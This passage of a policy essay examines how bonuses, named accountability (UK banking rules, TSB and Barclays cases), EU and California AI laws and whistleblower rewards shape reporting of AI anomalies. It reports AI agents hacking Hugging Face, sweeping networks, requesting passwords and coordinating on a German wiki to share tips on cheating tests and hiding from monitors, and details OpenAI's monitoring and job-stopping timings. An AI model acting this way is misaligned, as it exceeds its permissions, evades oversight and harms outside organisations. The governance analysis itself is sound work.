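She loses $1,100 by investigating. Even the highest possible safety score would add only $2,000, leaving her $100 short. She does worse if she gets credit only when the anomaly turns out to matter. If the chance of that is one in twenty, investigating earns her $50 on average and still costs her $2,100.

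The company could raise the weight on safety and lower the weight on shipping equally. With the original scores, she would break even when safety counted for about 18.5% of the bonus and shipping for 61.5%. But if the company credits her only for anomalies that matter, safety would have to count six times as much as shipping for her to break even, which no commercial firm is likely to accept.

It would be cheaper not to penalize her for the delay. If the company moves her deadline by a week whenever she investigates an anomaly, her shipping score stays at 100% and even a weight of 10% leaves her better off for investigating. Someone outside her team would have to approve each extension, or teams that were running late would start claiming anomalies in the week before a launch to get more time.

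## Naming one accountable person: Britain's rules for senior bankers

Facebook's company-wide rating gave each employee little reason to act, because everyone shared the results of each person's work. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that this problem can affect any group whose members share a gain or a loss. Since 2016, Britain has tried to avoid the problem in banking by making named senior managers personally accountable for particular parts of the business.

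Suppose ten managers will split a loss of 100 equally if a computer system fails, and any one of them could prevent the failure at a personal cost of 15. Acting would save each manager only 10, so none of them acts and the group loses 100.

When everyone's effort matters, no way of dividing the loss solves this. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) explains that Holmström assumed people can see the team's total output but not one another's effort. To choose well, each member would have to bear the full effect of her own work, which is a 100% share. A team of ten would need shares totaling 1,000%, but a team that divides its own result has only 100% to divide.

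An outsider can get round this by fining the team more than the loss. If a regulator fined every manager 100 after a failure, each would be willing to spend 15 to prevent one. But only one of the ten needs to act, so they would be back in the volunteer's dilemma, and its formula gives a 12% chance that nobody does. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, added that Holmström's solution does not generally hold for people who dislike risk. He found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a bad result, works in more cases than any other scheme that keeps the money within the team, though few employees would sign one.

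It is simpler to name one manager and make her bear more than 15 of the loss. She will then act if she can prevent the failure and expects to be penalized for it. If she thinks the chance of that is only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 150.

### Who answers for what

After the financial crisis of 2008, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. In its words, "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run it together. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes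 the main requirements:

- A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or head of operations.
- It must divide a list of prescribed responsibilities among its senior managers. They include outsourcing, the firm's culture and the effectiveness of its whistleblowing arrangements.
- Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of how the responsibilities fit together.
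- Each must take reasonable steps to keep her part of the business under control and within the rules. She may delegate work, but she must take care over how she does it.

The duty to take reasonable steps means that a bad outcome alone doesn't make a senior manager liable. The regulator has to identify a reasonable step the manager failed to take. Firms must also certify every year that less senior staff who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs, and basic conduct rules apply to almost all staff.

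Separate, older rules govern pay. Banks must defer part of the bonuses of people who can materially affect the bank's risks. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of £500,000, of which the bank defers £300,000. Two years later, when she has received £100,000 of the deferred part, a serious failure in her department comes to light. The bank can cancel the remaining £200,000 (malus) and try to recover what it has already paid her (clawback). Malus is easier because the bank still has the money. Deferral is a partial solution to the problem at Microsoft, where a security failure may emerge long after the board has paid that year's bonus.

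Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 events that led them to cut somebody's variable pay. The PRA could not confirm that the senior managers regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent.

### TSB and the supplier's letter

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform over a weekend in April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but online banking, telephone banking and branch systems failed. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took at least eight months to resolve, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer.

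Abarca's written responsibilities included designing and managing the move. TSB's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would cause instability. He shared the bank's duty to supervise outsourcing with another senior manager, but the relationship with the main supplier, SABIS, was his responsibility. SABIS belonged to TSB's Spanish parent company, and Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish arm before he joined TSB.

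SABIS in turn relied on 85 subcontractors. TSB had already put a few services on the new platform, and all had run into problems, but it never formally reassessed whether SABIS could deliver the rest. On 5 April, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was comfortable the platform would be ready, though some tests were unfinished. Three of its four critical subcontractors had told it they were prepared, and the fourth did so five days later. The PRA found that these confirmations were partly statements of good intention or expectation, and most came with a list of work still to do.

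Abarca did not ask for an updated letter or check whether SABIS had examined its subcontractors' claims. On 17 April he assured the board, in one paragraph, that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied with its confirmation. The board's papers included a 972-page memorandum but not the letter. In the memorandum, the executives vouched for their departments' readiness in statements that were identical apart from Abarca's extra paragraph.

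The board relied on Abarca, who relied on SABIS, which relied on its subcontractors. Naming Abarca as the owner made it his job to ask the hard questions but did not ensure that he asked them. He had been instrumental in postponing the move the year before, so fear of delay is not an obvious explanation. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

The PRA set the fine at 15% of his annual income of £777,357, then reduced it by 30% because he settled. He paid £81,620, five years after the failure. The two regulators had already fined TSB itself £48.65 million.

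The person an AI company names as accountable could make the same mistake with a supplier's assurance that a model is safe. The company could require her to obtain the test results and show the people making the final decision which tests are unfinished.

### Barclays and the anonymous letter

In June 2016 a member of Barclays' board received a letter from a "John Q. Public", who claimed to be a shareholder. It criticised the hiring of a senior employee and the way that Jes Staley, the chief executive, had dealt with concerns about that person at a previous employer. A second letter, supposedly from Barclays staff, made similar complaints. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2018) to Staley sets out what followed:

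- 28 June: Staley asked the bank's security department to identify the author of the first letter.
- 29 June: Senior colleagues, including the head of compliance, advised him not to. He accepted this, and the security department stopped.
- 8 July: Compliance told him that the complaints about recruitment appeared unsubstantiated. He wrongly took this to mean that it no longer considered the first letter a whistleblowing case, and did not check.
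- 11 July: He told the security department that he had clearance to try again.
- 27 July: Contacts in the United States supplied the time, place and cost of the postage.
- 3 August: The security department reported that it could not get video of the purchase or identify the author.

Staley believed that the letter's author was a malicious outsider, and Barclays' whistleblowing policy protected only employees at the time. But the letter was partly about him, so he had a conflict of interest and should have left the investigation to compliance. The FCA called this a failure of care, not of integrity. This was the first case under the new regime. Each regulator set its fine at 10% of his annual income. After a discount for settling, he paid £642,430 in total, about 14% of a year's income. Barclays also made a "very significant adjustment" to his pay, according to Central Banking's *UK regulators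 fine Barclays chief for whistleblowing failure*.

The case could have either encouraged or discouraged Barclays staff from reporting problems. The regulators had punished the chief executive for trying to identify a critic, but he had kept his job, and the critic stayed anonymous only because the search failed. The conditions the regulators placed on the bank may have protected staff more than the punishment did. Until the end of 2020, Barclays had to report every attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and the senior managers responsible for whistleblowing had to vouch personally for the system each year.

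The security staff had learned in June that tracing the author was unacceptable. The PRA's chronology does not mention any of them asking compliance whether Staley really had clearance. They would have had a reason to refuse him if the rules had allowed only compliance to authorise such a search and required it to tell the security department directly.

The FCA later banned Staley from senior roles in finance, and a tribunal dismissed his challenge in 2025. That case concerned a different letter, which he had approved as chief executive, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025).

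### How much the regime has changed

In the PRA's 2020 survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had meaningfully improved behaviour. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the sample covered less than 10% of regulated firms. A bigger problem is that the regulator ran the survey, and few firms want to tell their regulator that its rules don't work. The PRA advised caution for this reason.

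A separate survey by the Banking Standards Board asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because employees were judging their bosses and the regulator did not run the survey. But the set of banks surveyed changed over time, and there was no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime. The survey also did not measure whether staff reported more problems.

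Penalties have been rare. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports that by September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. The article contrasts this with almost 50,000 regulated firms, which is a little unfair because most had joined only the previous December. Investigations are also slow. The FCA had 47 open cases against senior managers in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) records that several respondents to a government review worried that managers would come to expect no punishment.

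If a manager with Abarca's income thought a serious failure carried a one in ten chance of a fine like his, the expected fine would be about £8,000, or 1% of a year's pay. That alone would persuade few people to delay a project their bonus depends on. Losing deferred pay, spending years under investigation and becoming hard to employ are probably stronger deterrents.

The PRA says it uses the regime mainly for supervision. When its supervisors find a risk, they ask in writing which senior manager will deal with it. About 70% of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. The regime seems to work more by assigning duties than by imposing sanctions, though the few fines show managers that the duties are enforced.

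### Objections from the banks

Personal liability encourages people to collect documents that will defend them later. Respondents told HM Treasury that the regulators seemed to put process ahead of results, and that unclear guidance could lead firms to do more than the rules required. TSB's 972-page memorandum illustrates the danger of excessive paperwork. The PRA can reply that it fined Abarca despite the paperwork, because none of it established that SABIS was ready. Other managers may conclude that they need better evidence, but some will just collect more documents.

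A named person can also become a scapegoat. TSB had a board, a risk department, internal auditors and consultants who wrote more than 40 reports, so Abarca was probably not the only person who made mistakes. But the regulators punished the bank far more heavily than him, and the PRA identified specific things he should have done. The PRA's approach is close to Thompson's test for responsibility among many hands, which judges people by what they contributed and what they should have known. The risk is greater inside a company, where the executives who choose the culprit may be protecting themselves.

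Good candidates might refuse a job that carries such risks. Most firms told the PRA that they could still recruit the people they needed, but some had trouble attracting specialists in information technology and digital services, partly because those skills were in high demand and partly because people outside finance were less familiar with the regime. An AI company would recruit from much the same group. It could reassure candidates by writing down what counts as reasonable steps and giving the owner the authority and staff to take them.

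The last objection is that everyone else will leave the problem to the named person, as can happen when an anomaly has an owner. TSB's directors did something similar when they accepted Abarca's paragraph without seeing the letter behind it. To counter this, the regime keeps directors' collective duties and requires almost all staff to act with care and be open with regulators. These rules are too general to clearly require a junior employee to pass on an odd test result, so a firm has to add that duty itself.

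### Lighter rules, and the question of AI

In July 2025 the government proposed changing the law as part of a plan to halve the regime's burden on firms. It wanted to remove the annual certification of about 139,000 less senior staff from the statute and let the regulators design a lighter replacement. It also proposed reducing the number of senior management functions and letting firms fill some of them without advance approval. HM Treasury has since set out its final package in its response to the consultation, also titled *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*.

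The regulators made a first round of changes under their existing powers in April 2026. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) lists changes to temporary appointments, references and statements of responsibilities, among others. A second round is due for consultation later in the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms* (2026). The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) still describes personal accountability at the top as a foundation of sound risk management.

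One 2025 proposal would give firms up to six months to send regulators an updated statement of responsibilities. This would save paperwork in a stable bank. But if a company reorganises its AI teams every few months, the regulators' copy could name someone who has moved to another job, so the company would need to keep its own current list of who is responsible for what.

No senior management function is specifically for AI. The head of operations answers for a bank's technology, which presumably includes its AI systems unless the bank decides otherwise. Some respondents to the government's review wanted the functions revised to cover AI, but the 2025 proposals aimed to reduce the number of functions. The PRA said in 2020 that it preferred to use existing roles for new risks such as algorithmic trading, and the FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI.

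In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published in January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to issue guidance by the end of the year. The guidance would explain, among other things, how much assurance senior managers need about AI systems that could harm customers.

Suppose a bank buys a model that helps decide who gets a loan, and after an update the model starts rejecting creditworthy applicants. The head of operations is responsible for the technology, the head of lending for the loans and the chief risk officer for checking models, so each could assume that one of the others is dealing with the problem. The bank can prevent this by listing the model in one manager's statement of responsibilities. Under the PRA's reasoning in the TSB case, that manager could not simply accept the supplier's assurance that the update was safe. The regime would not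 normally cover the supplier's own managers, whose duties depend on separate laws for AI developers.

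## Laws that make AI developers assign responsibility and protect reporters

A bank can make one of its managers responsible for a model it buys, but the developer usually knows far more about the model's faults. The European Union and California have both written rules on who inside a developer is responsible for severe risks, which reports staff can make without risking punishment, and how soon the developer must tell the authorities about an incident.

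### Owners and monitors in the European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, because a failure or misuse of these models could cause large-scale harm. The Act calls this systemic risk. A company can show it meets the duties by signing a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

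Under Commitment 8 of the code, a company must define four kinds of responsibility:

- Ownership: the executives who run research or product development manage the risks that their work creates and lead the response to serious incidents. They give narrower duties to the operational managers below them.
- Support and monitoring: another executive, such as a chief risk officer, checks how the owners manage the risks. She may not also run research or products.
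- Oversight: a committee of the board, or another independent body, supervises the whole arrangement.
- Assurance: an internal auditor or someone similar tells the board whether the arrangement is adequate.

Regulators presume that a company following this pattern has met the requirement, though it may choose a different pattern. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

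The code gives ownership of risks to the executives with the most to gain from moving fast. This helps because a head of research can stop a test run by her own staff, whereas a risk officer might have to persuade her to stop it. But she also has launch dates to meet, and Porter and colleagues warned against giving this role to someone whose other duties conflict with it. The separate monitor partly makes up for this conflict, but Commitment 8 gives the monitor no power to pause a test, and the monitor can object only to what they hear about.

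Companies that sign also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code lists possible signs of one, though a company need not show them all. They include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal channels that people use and managers act on. The survey answers and the use of the channels are probably the most informative, because a company can't produce them just by writing a policy.

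One of the code's examples is that incentives should discourage excessive risk-taking, but it mentions only staff who assess and reduce systemic risk. The product manager in the password case may not be one of them, so a company could follow the example and still pay him a bonus for launching on time. Another example is that the company doesn't retaliate against people who take information about systemic risks to the authorities. This example doesn't mention an engineer who tells only her manager.

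### What OpenAI published about responsibility

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how little a company has to publish about who is responsible for risks. The document is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the one OpenAI keeps for the EU. Its section on responsibility assigns compliance with California's law to OpenAI OpCo LLC and compliance with the European code to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The section doesn't name an executive or a job title as the owner or monitor of any risk.

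OpenAI may well have named the responsible people in the full version of its framework, because the code requires the company to describe how it allocates responsibility. But a reader of the published version learns only which company is responsible, whereas a British regulator can look up which manager answers for a bank's technology. This matters because a person has to decide whether to stop a test, even if the company pays any fine.

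The part on incidents is also general. Employees can escalate a potential AI safety incident, and an internal plan sets out how to judge its severity and which teams to notify. The published text doesn't include the plan's details or identify who decides. It does list the officers who may propose changes to the framework, including the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel.

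### Deadlines that start when the company knows

The European code also sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and to national authorities where relevant:

| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company | 5 days |
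| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

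OpenAI found its connection to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July 2026, so a five-day limit would have expired on 25 July. What its staff saw in May and June would probably not have triggered the limit, because the agents had not yet attacked another company.

This kind of deadline gives a company a reason to move quickly once it knows, but not to find out sooner. The code doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. If an on-call engineer's suspicion counts as the company's, managers need to hear of it almost at once, so they have good reason to make escalation fast. If only a senior person's knowledge counts, the company gains time whenever a report is delayed before reaching that person.

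To make reporting less risky, the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also calls for companies to keep records before a serious incident happens, because information about what led to an incident is often scattered or lost by the time they learn of it. The June findings at OpenAI seem to have been scattered or lost in a similar way.

Some events fit none of the categories. For example, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki without causing any obvious security breach or measurable harm. The company said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that OpenAI had signed the European code, but concedes that the code has the same gap. A near miss alone also has no reporting deadline, although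 it may oblige a company to revise its risk report on a model, and the company must include any related pattern of near misses in its final report on a serious incident.

Companies also have to judge whether an event is serious enough to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident named after RubyGems, a public library of software packages, though it was in contact with the AI Office. The article adds that the law isn't entirely clear about the severity required. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a training company's blog post, describes the opposite case. If a company's lawyers can't be sure where the threshold lies, its engineers shouldn't have to apply it, so they need a rule to report internally anything that might qualify.

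### Models that only the developer uses

It is also disputed whether the European duties apply to a model that its developer is still testing or uses only internally. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as models built and used solely for scientific research.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act generally applies once a company starts using a model internally, though it calls the question open. On this reading, the exemption for testing covers only the period before any use, inside or outside the company, and the exemption for models solely for scientific research doesn't cover a model that helps develop products. The main counterargument is that, for general-purpose models, the Act refers to placing them on the market and not to putting them into service. Apollo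 replies that a model counts as placed on the market once the developer has built it into a working system.

The Hugging Face attack is a hard case even on Apollo's reading, because the agents were taking a test, not doing the company's work. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, experts doubt that the Act covers the attack, but a Commission official told Euronews that it could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI had to report this incident but companies may not have to report future ones. The July tests also included a commercial model, which may make it harder to treat them purely as pre-release research.

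Whether European reporting duties cover unreleased models matters to staff, because developers see new behaviour in those models first. If the duties don't cover them, an engineer who wants to stop a test can't tell her manager that European law may require a report.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these companies on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The office can fine companies for misleading or incomplete answers and evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also broken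 into other organisations' systems.

By mid-October the Commission had announced no violation and no penalty. In July, officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Hardwareluxx reports that the Commission later found the voluntary information inadequate. This fits the AI Office's stated approach of talking to companies first and using formal powers if that fails, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. None of the requests described so far deals with how a company assigns responsibility or treats staff who report, so those parts of the code remain untested.

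Employees can also contact the AI Office directly. The experts who led the drafting of the code had warned of gaps in the legal protection of whistleblowers and recommended a dedicated channel. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the office's current tool, which lets engineers, contractors and others send reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously.

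### Which employees California protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, expressly covers internal use, which avoids the European dispute. Large developers must manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally and send the state summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and several duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

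A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The risk counts only if the model would do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

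Employees' protection depends on their job and on what they report. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees under California contracts are protected when they report a violation of the law. Only "covered employees" are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. These employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but the Institute considers it unclear exactly who belongs to this group.

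SB 53 almost certainly covers the safety engineer among the six people who saw the AI agent request a password, and it probably covers the two security engineers. It may not cover the researchers and the product manager. Even the safety engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company had broken the law. A rejected password request would hardly be enough. SB 53 therefore protects people only once they can explain why something is dangerous, and nobody can do that yet for an anomaly.

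A company could close part of this gap through its own safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a company that breaks its own framework violates the law, and any employee who reports the violation is protected. If a company promised in its framework to investigate every unexplained request for a password within a day, a manager who ignored one would put the company in breach. But this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because each specific promise adds a way for the company to violate the law.

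### Monthly updates and quarterly reports

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those whom the report accuses.

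The monthly update gives people a reason to believe that reporting isn't futile. The quarterly update to directors makes it harder for managers to suppress a warning, as some OpenAI employees said their managers had done with concerns about monitoring. Directors who have received the update also can't claim later that they didn't know, as senior British bankers did after 2008.

The timetable is far too slow for a test that is going wrong. If an OpenAI engineer had used such a channel on 28 June 2026, the day after the port-sweep alert, the company could have waited until late July to send its first update and until September to tell its directors. The agents had broken into Hugging Face by then.

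Employees who suffer retaliation have a fairly strong position in court. A covered employee only has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and the company may have to pay her legal fees if she wins.

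SB 53 lets a covered employee use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but its ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with an honest but weakly supported worry can therefore send a report with only her anonymity to protect her, and anonymity is hard to keep in a small team.

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, found that OpenAI's written policy met SB 53's core requirements but didn't expressly promise the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may provide them in practice.

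### Fifteen days and a million dollars

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These deadlines rarely apply because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), death or injury from loss of control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke this. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and any damage was presumably far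 below $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' conduct fitted the fourth kind.

In California, a large developer that fails to report, makes a materially false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fine. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million under the AI Act, compared with $1 million per violation in California. If a company expects a report to cost it more than $1 million in lawsuits and lost customers, California's fine for a single violation is too small to make it file one.

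California also exempts incident reports and employees' reports from its public records law, so a journalist or a competitor can't get them through a records request. This makes reporting less risky, which may encourage it more than the fine does. Aviation's reporting schemes depend on similar confidentiality.

There is no public evidence yet on whether employees in California use these protections. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of their reports, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. According to The Next Web, the attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face hack, but the investigation is not known to involve SB 53's rules on staff.

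New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A company can't meet this deadline if a concern is passed between teams for a week.

Employees outside California may have no protection when they report a danger that breaks no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect AI staff across the United States, including those who report only to their employer. Congress had not passed it when AIWI reviewed the law in January 2026.

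### Paying people who go to the regulator

SB 53 protects employees who report but doesn't pay them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does pay for information, under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Someone who voluntarily gives it original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives 10% to 30% of the money collected, or $2 million to $6 million if $20 million is collected.

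An AI engineer could earn such an award only if her company had broken securities law, for example by misleading investors about a known danger. She would also earn nothing for the most useful kind of warning, an early report that leads the company to repair the fault, because there would be no penalty to share. She stands to gain more if the problem grows into a scandal. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, which weakens the incentive to wait but doesn't reverse it.

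Tips to the programme rose from about 3,000 in the 2012 fiscal year to nearly 25,000 in 2024, according to the SEC's annual reports, but two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips. The SEC made awards to 47 people that year, mostly for older tips. A success rate can't be calculated from these figures, but clearly only a small fraction of tips earn an award. As with paid reports in hospitals, it is hard to tell from a rising count how many tips are useful.

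Companies feared that employees would skip internal channels and go straight to the SEC for the money. The SEC tries to prevent this through its rules. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as having reported to it on the date of her internal report. Using the company's channel can also increase her award. According to the SEC, about four in five insiders who won awards had raised the matter internally or understood that their superiors already knew. This is reassuring, but the figure covers only people whose tips led to awards.

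The law on retaliation, by contrast, gives employees a reason to report outside their company. AIWI points out that under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Digital Realty*, Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation doesn't protect employees who report only inside their company; they have to tell the SEC as well. AIWI also cites a finding by Kohn and colleagues that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may be riskier. The figure alone can't establish this, because if 95% of whistleblowers reported internally, they could make up 90% of the retaliation cases and still face a lower risk than those who reported externally.

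If staff reported to a regulator instead of the company, the delay would do more damage with AI anomalies than with most frauds, because a regulator can investigate a false statement to investors months later but can't immediately pause an AI agent. Legislators who wanted to pay AI staff for tips could require a prompt internal report as a condition of the award, unless that report would go to the person accused. They would also have to protect staff from retaliation for the internal report, which Dodd-Frank does not do.

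## What AI companies changed in 2026, and the dispute over three dismissals

California's SB 53 requires large developers to give some staff an anonymous way to report dangers, but each company still decides who gets alerts at night and who may stop a test. OpenAI changed many of these arrangements after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Around 1 October, it dismissed three safety researchers. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information, but two of them say the company objected to how they had dealt with outside safety organisations. The new arrangements should make it easier to act on anomalies, but the dismissals may have made some staff more afraid to talk about them.

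### From an alert to a stopped test

In its August technical report, OpenAI promised a protocol for escalating misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, and described new monitoring. It added a reporting channel in September and a central way to stop research jobs in November. Each change addresses a different reason why staff overlook an anomaly, keep quiet about it or fail to act:

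| Arrangement | Obstacle it should remove |
|---|---|
| A list of behaviours that trigger escalation, graded by severity | Staff can't tell whether an odd event matters, and take their colleagues' calm as a sign that it doesn't |
| Specified teams for each response | Each team assumes that another is dealing with it |
| Rules on who may pause, isolate or restart a system | Staff don't know who can decide |
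| Automatic alerts meant to reach staff within 30 minutes | Nobody notices |
| A pause if staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false | Responders hesitate because they would have to justify stopping a test |
| A channel through which any employee can flag an incident | Reporting seems futile |
| Control Room, which can cut off a job within 35 seconds | Staff have no quick way to stop a test |

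None of these protects people from retaliation for reporting or rewards them for doing so. When OpenAI published the report on 26 August, it was still writing the protocol behind the first three.

A list of triggers for escalation would have been useful in May. OpenAI plans to include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. An internal team saw roughly this when it noticed the message board and the disallowed internet access. With a written list, the team's members would not have had to judge from one another's reactions whether to escalate. The six employees in the database example could also have cited a rule, since the agent's request for a password could count as an attempt to get round a boundary. But staff would still need a general duty to report whatever the list leaves out.

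The alerts come from AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning and check its actions. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after worrying activity surfaces, and the most serious alerts page people at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, so an agent could continue for about an hour before being stopped.

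The attack on Hugging Face suggests that a one-hour response time may be only just short enough. On 11 July an agent built a file designed to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers. It uploaded the file 83 minutes later and obtained internal settings within three minutes. If a monitor had flagged the agent while it was building the file, responders who took the full hour would have stopped it about 20 minutes before the upload. If the monitor had flagged only the upload, they would have stopped the agent nearly an hour after it obtained the settings.

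The second half-hour makes pausing the default. A responder no longer has to prove that a test is dangerous before she interrupts a colleague's research, and she can point to the rule if the colleague complains. The rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June to let the hacking test continue after the port-sweep alert. That alert was not false in the sense that agents really were sweeping the network, but responders who think they have found an innocent explanation may feel that they have shown it to be false. OpenAI could remove this ambiguity by counting an alert as false only if the activity did not happen or the test's settings expressly allowed it.

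The monitoring is compulsory for evaluations and for training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, whenever the work involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This ongoing expense makes the reform more credible than a written promise, but it also makes the monitoring an obvious thing to cut when a research team runs short of computing power.

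*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. Each research job gets an identification number, and whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a monitoring system asks for the job to end, Control Room refuses the job's further requests. The refusal can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the software briefly stores Control Room's recent answers to cope with the number of requests. Any job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe to run. If Control Room breaks down, no job gets any output.

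Any Toyota worker can pull the cord, whereas Raj describes stop requests from monitoring systems. The 35 seconds also matter less than the time people take to decide. Responders took 22 days after the June alert to begin shutting down the hacking tests.

### The wiki incident and the September channel

OpenAI announced its reporting channel soon after outsiders exposed an incident it had not disclosed. For about two months in 2026, its agents used DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents made more than 15,000, according to the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers whose findings Nolan describes. The agents swapped tips on cheating in tests, hacking and hiding from human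 monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI's web addresses came to the site. The Nightingale researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. If so, staff noticed the problem, understood it and acted, unlike in the message board case in May.

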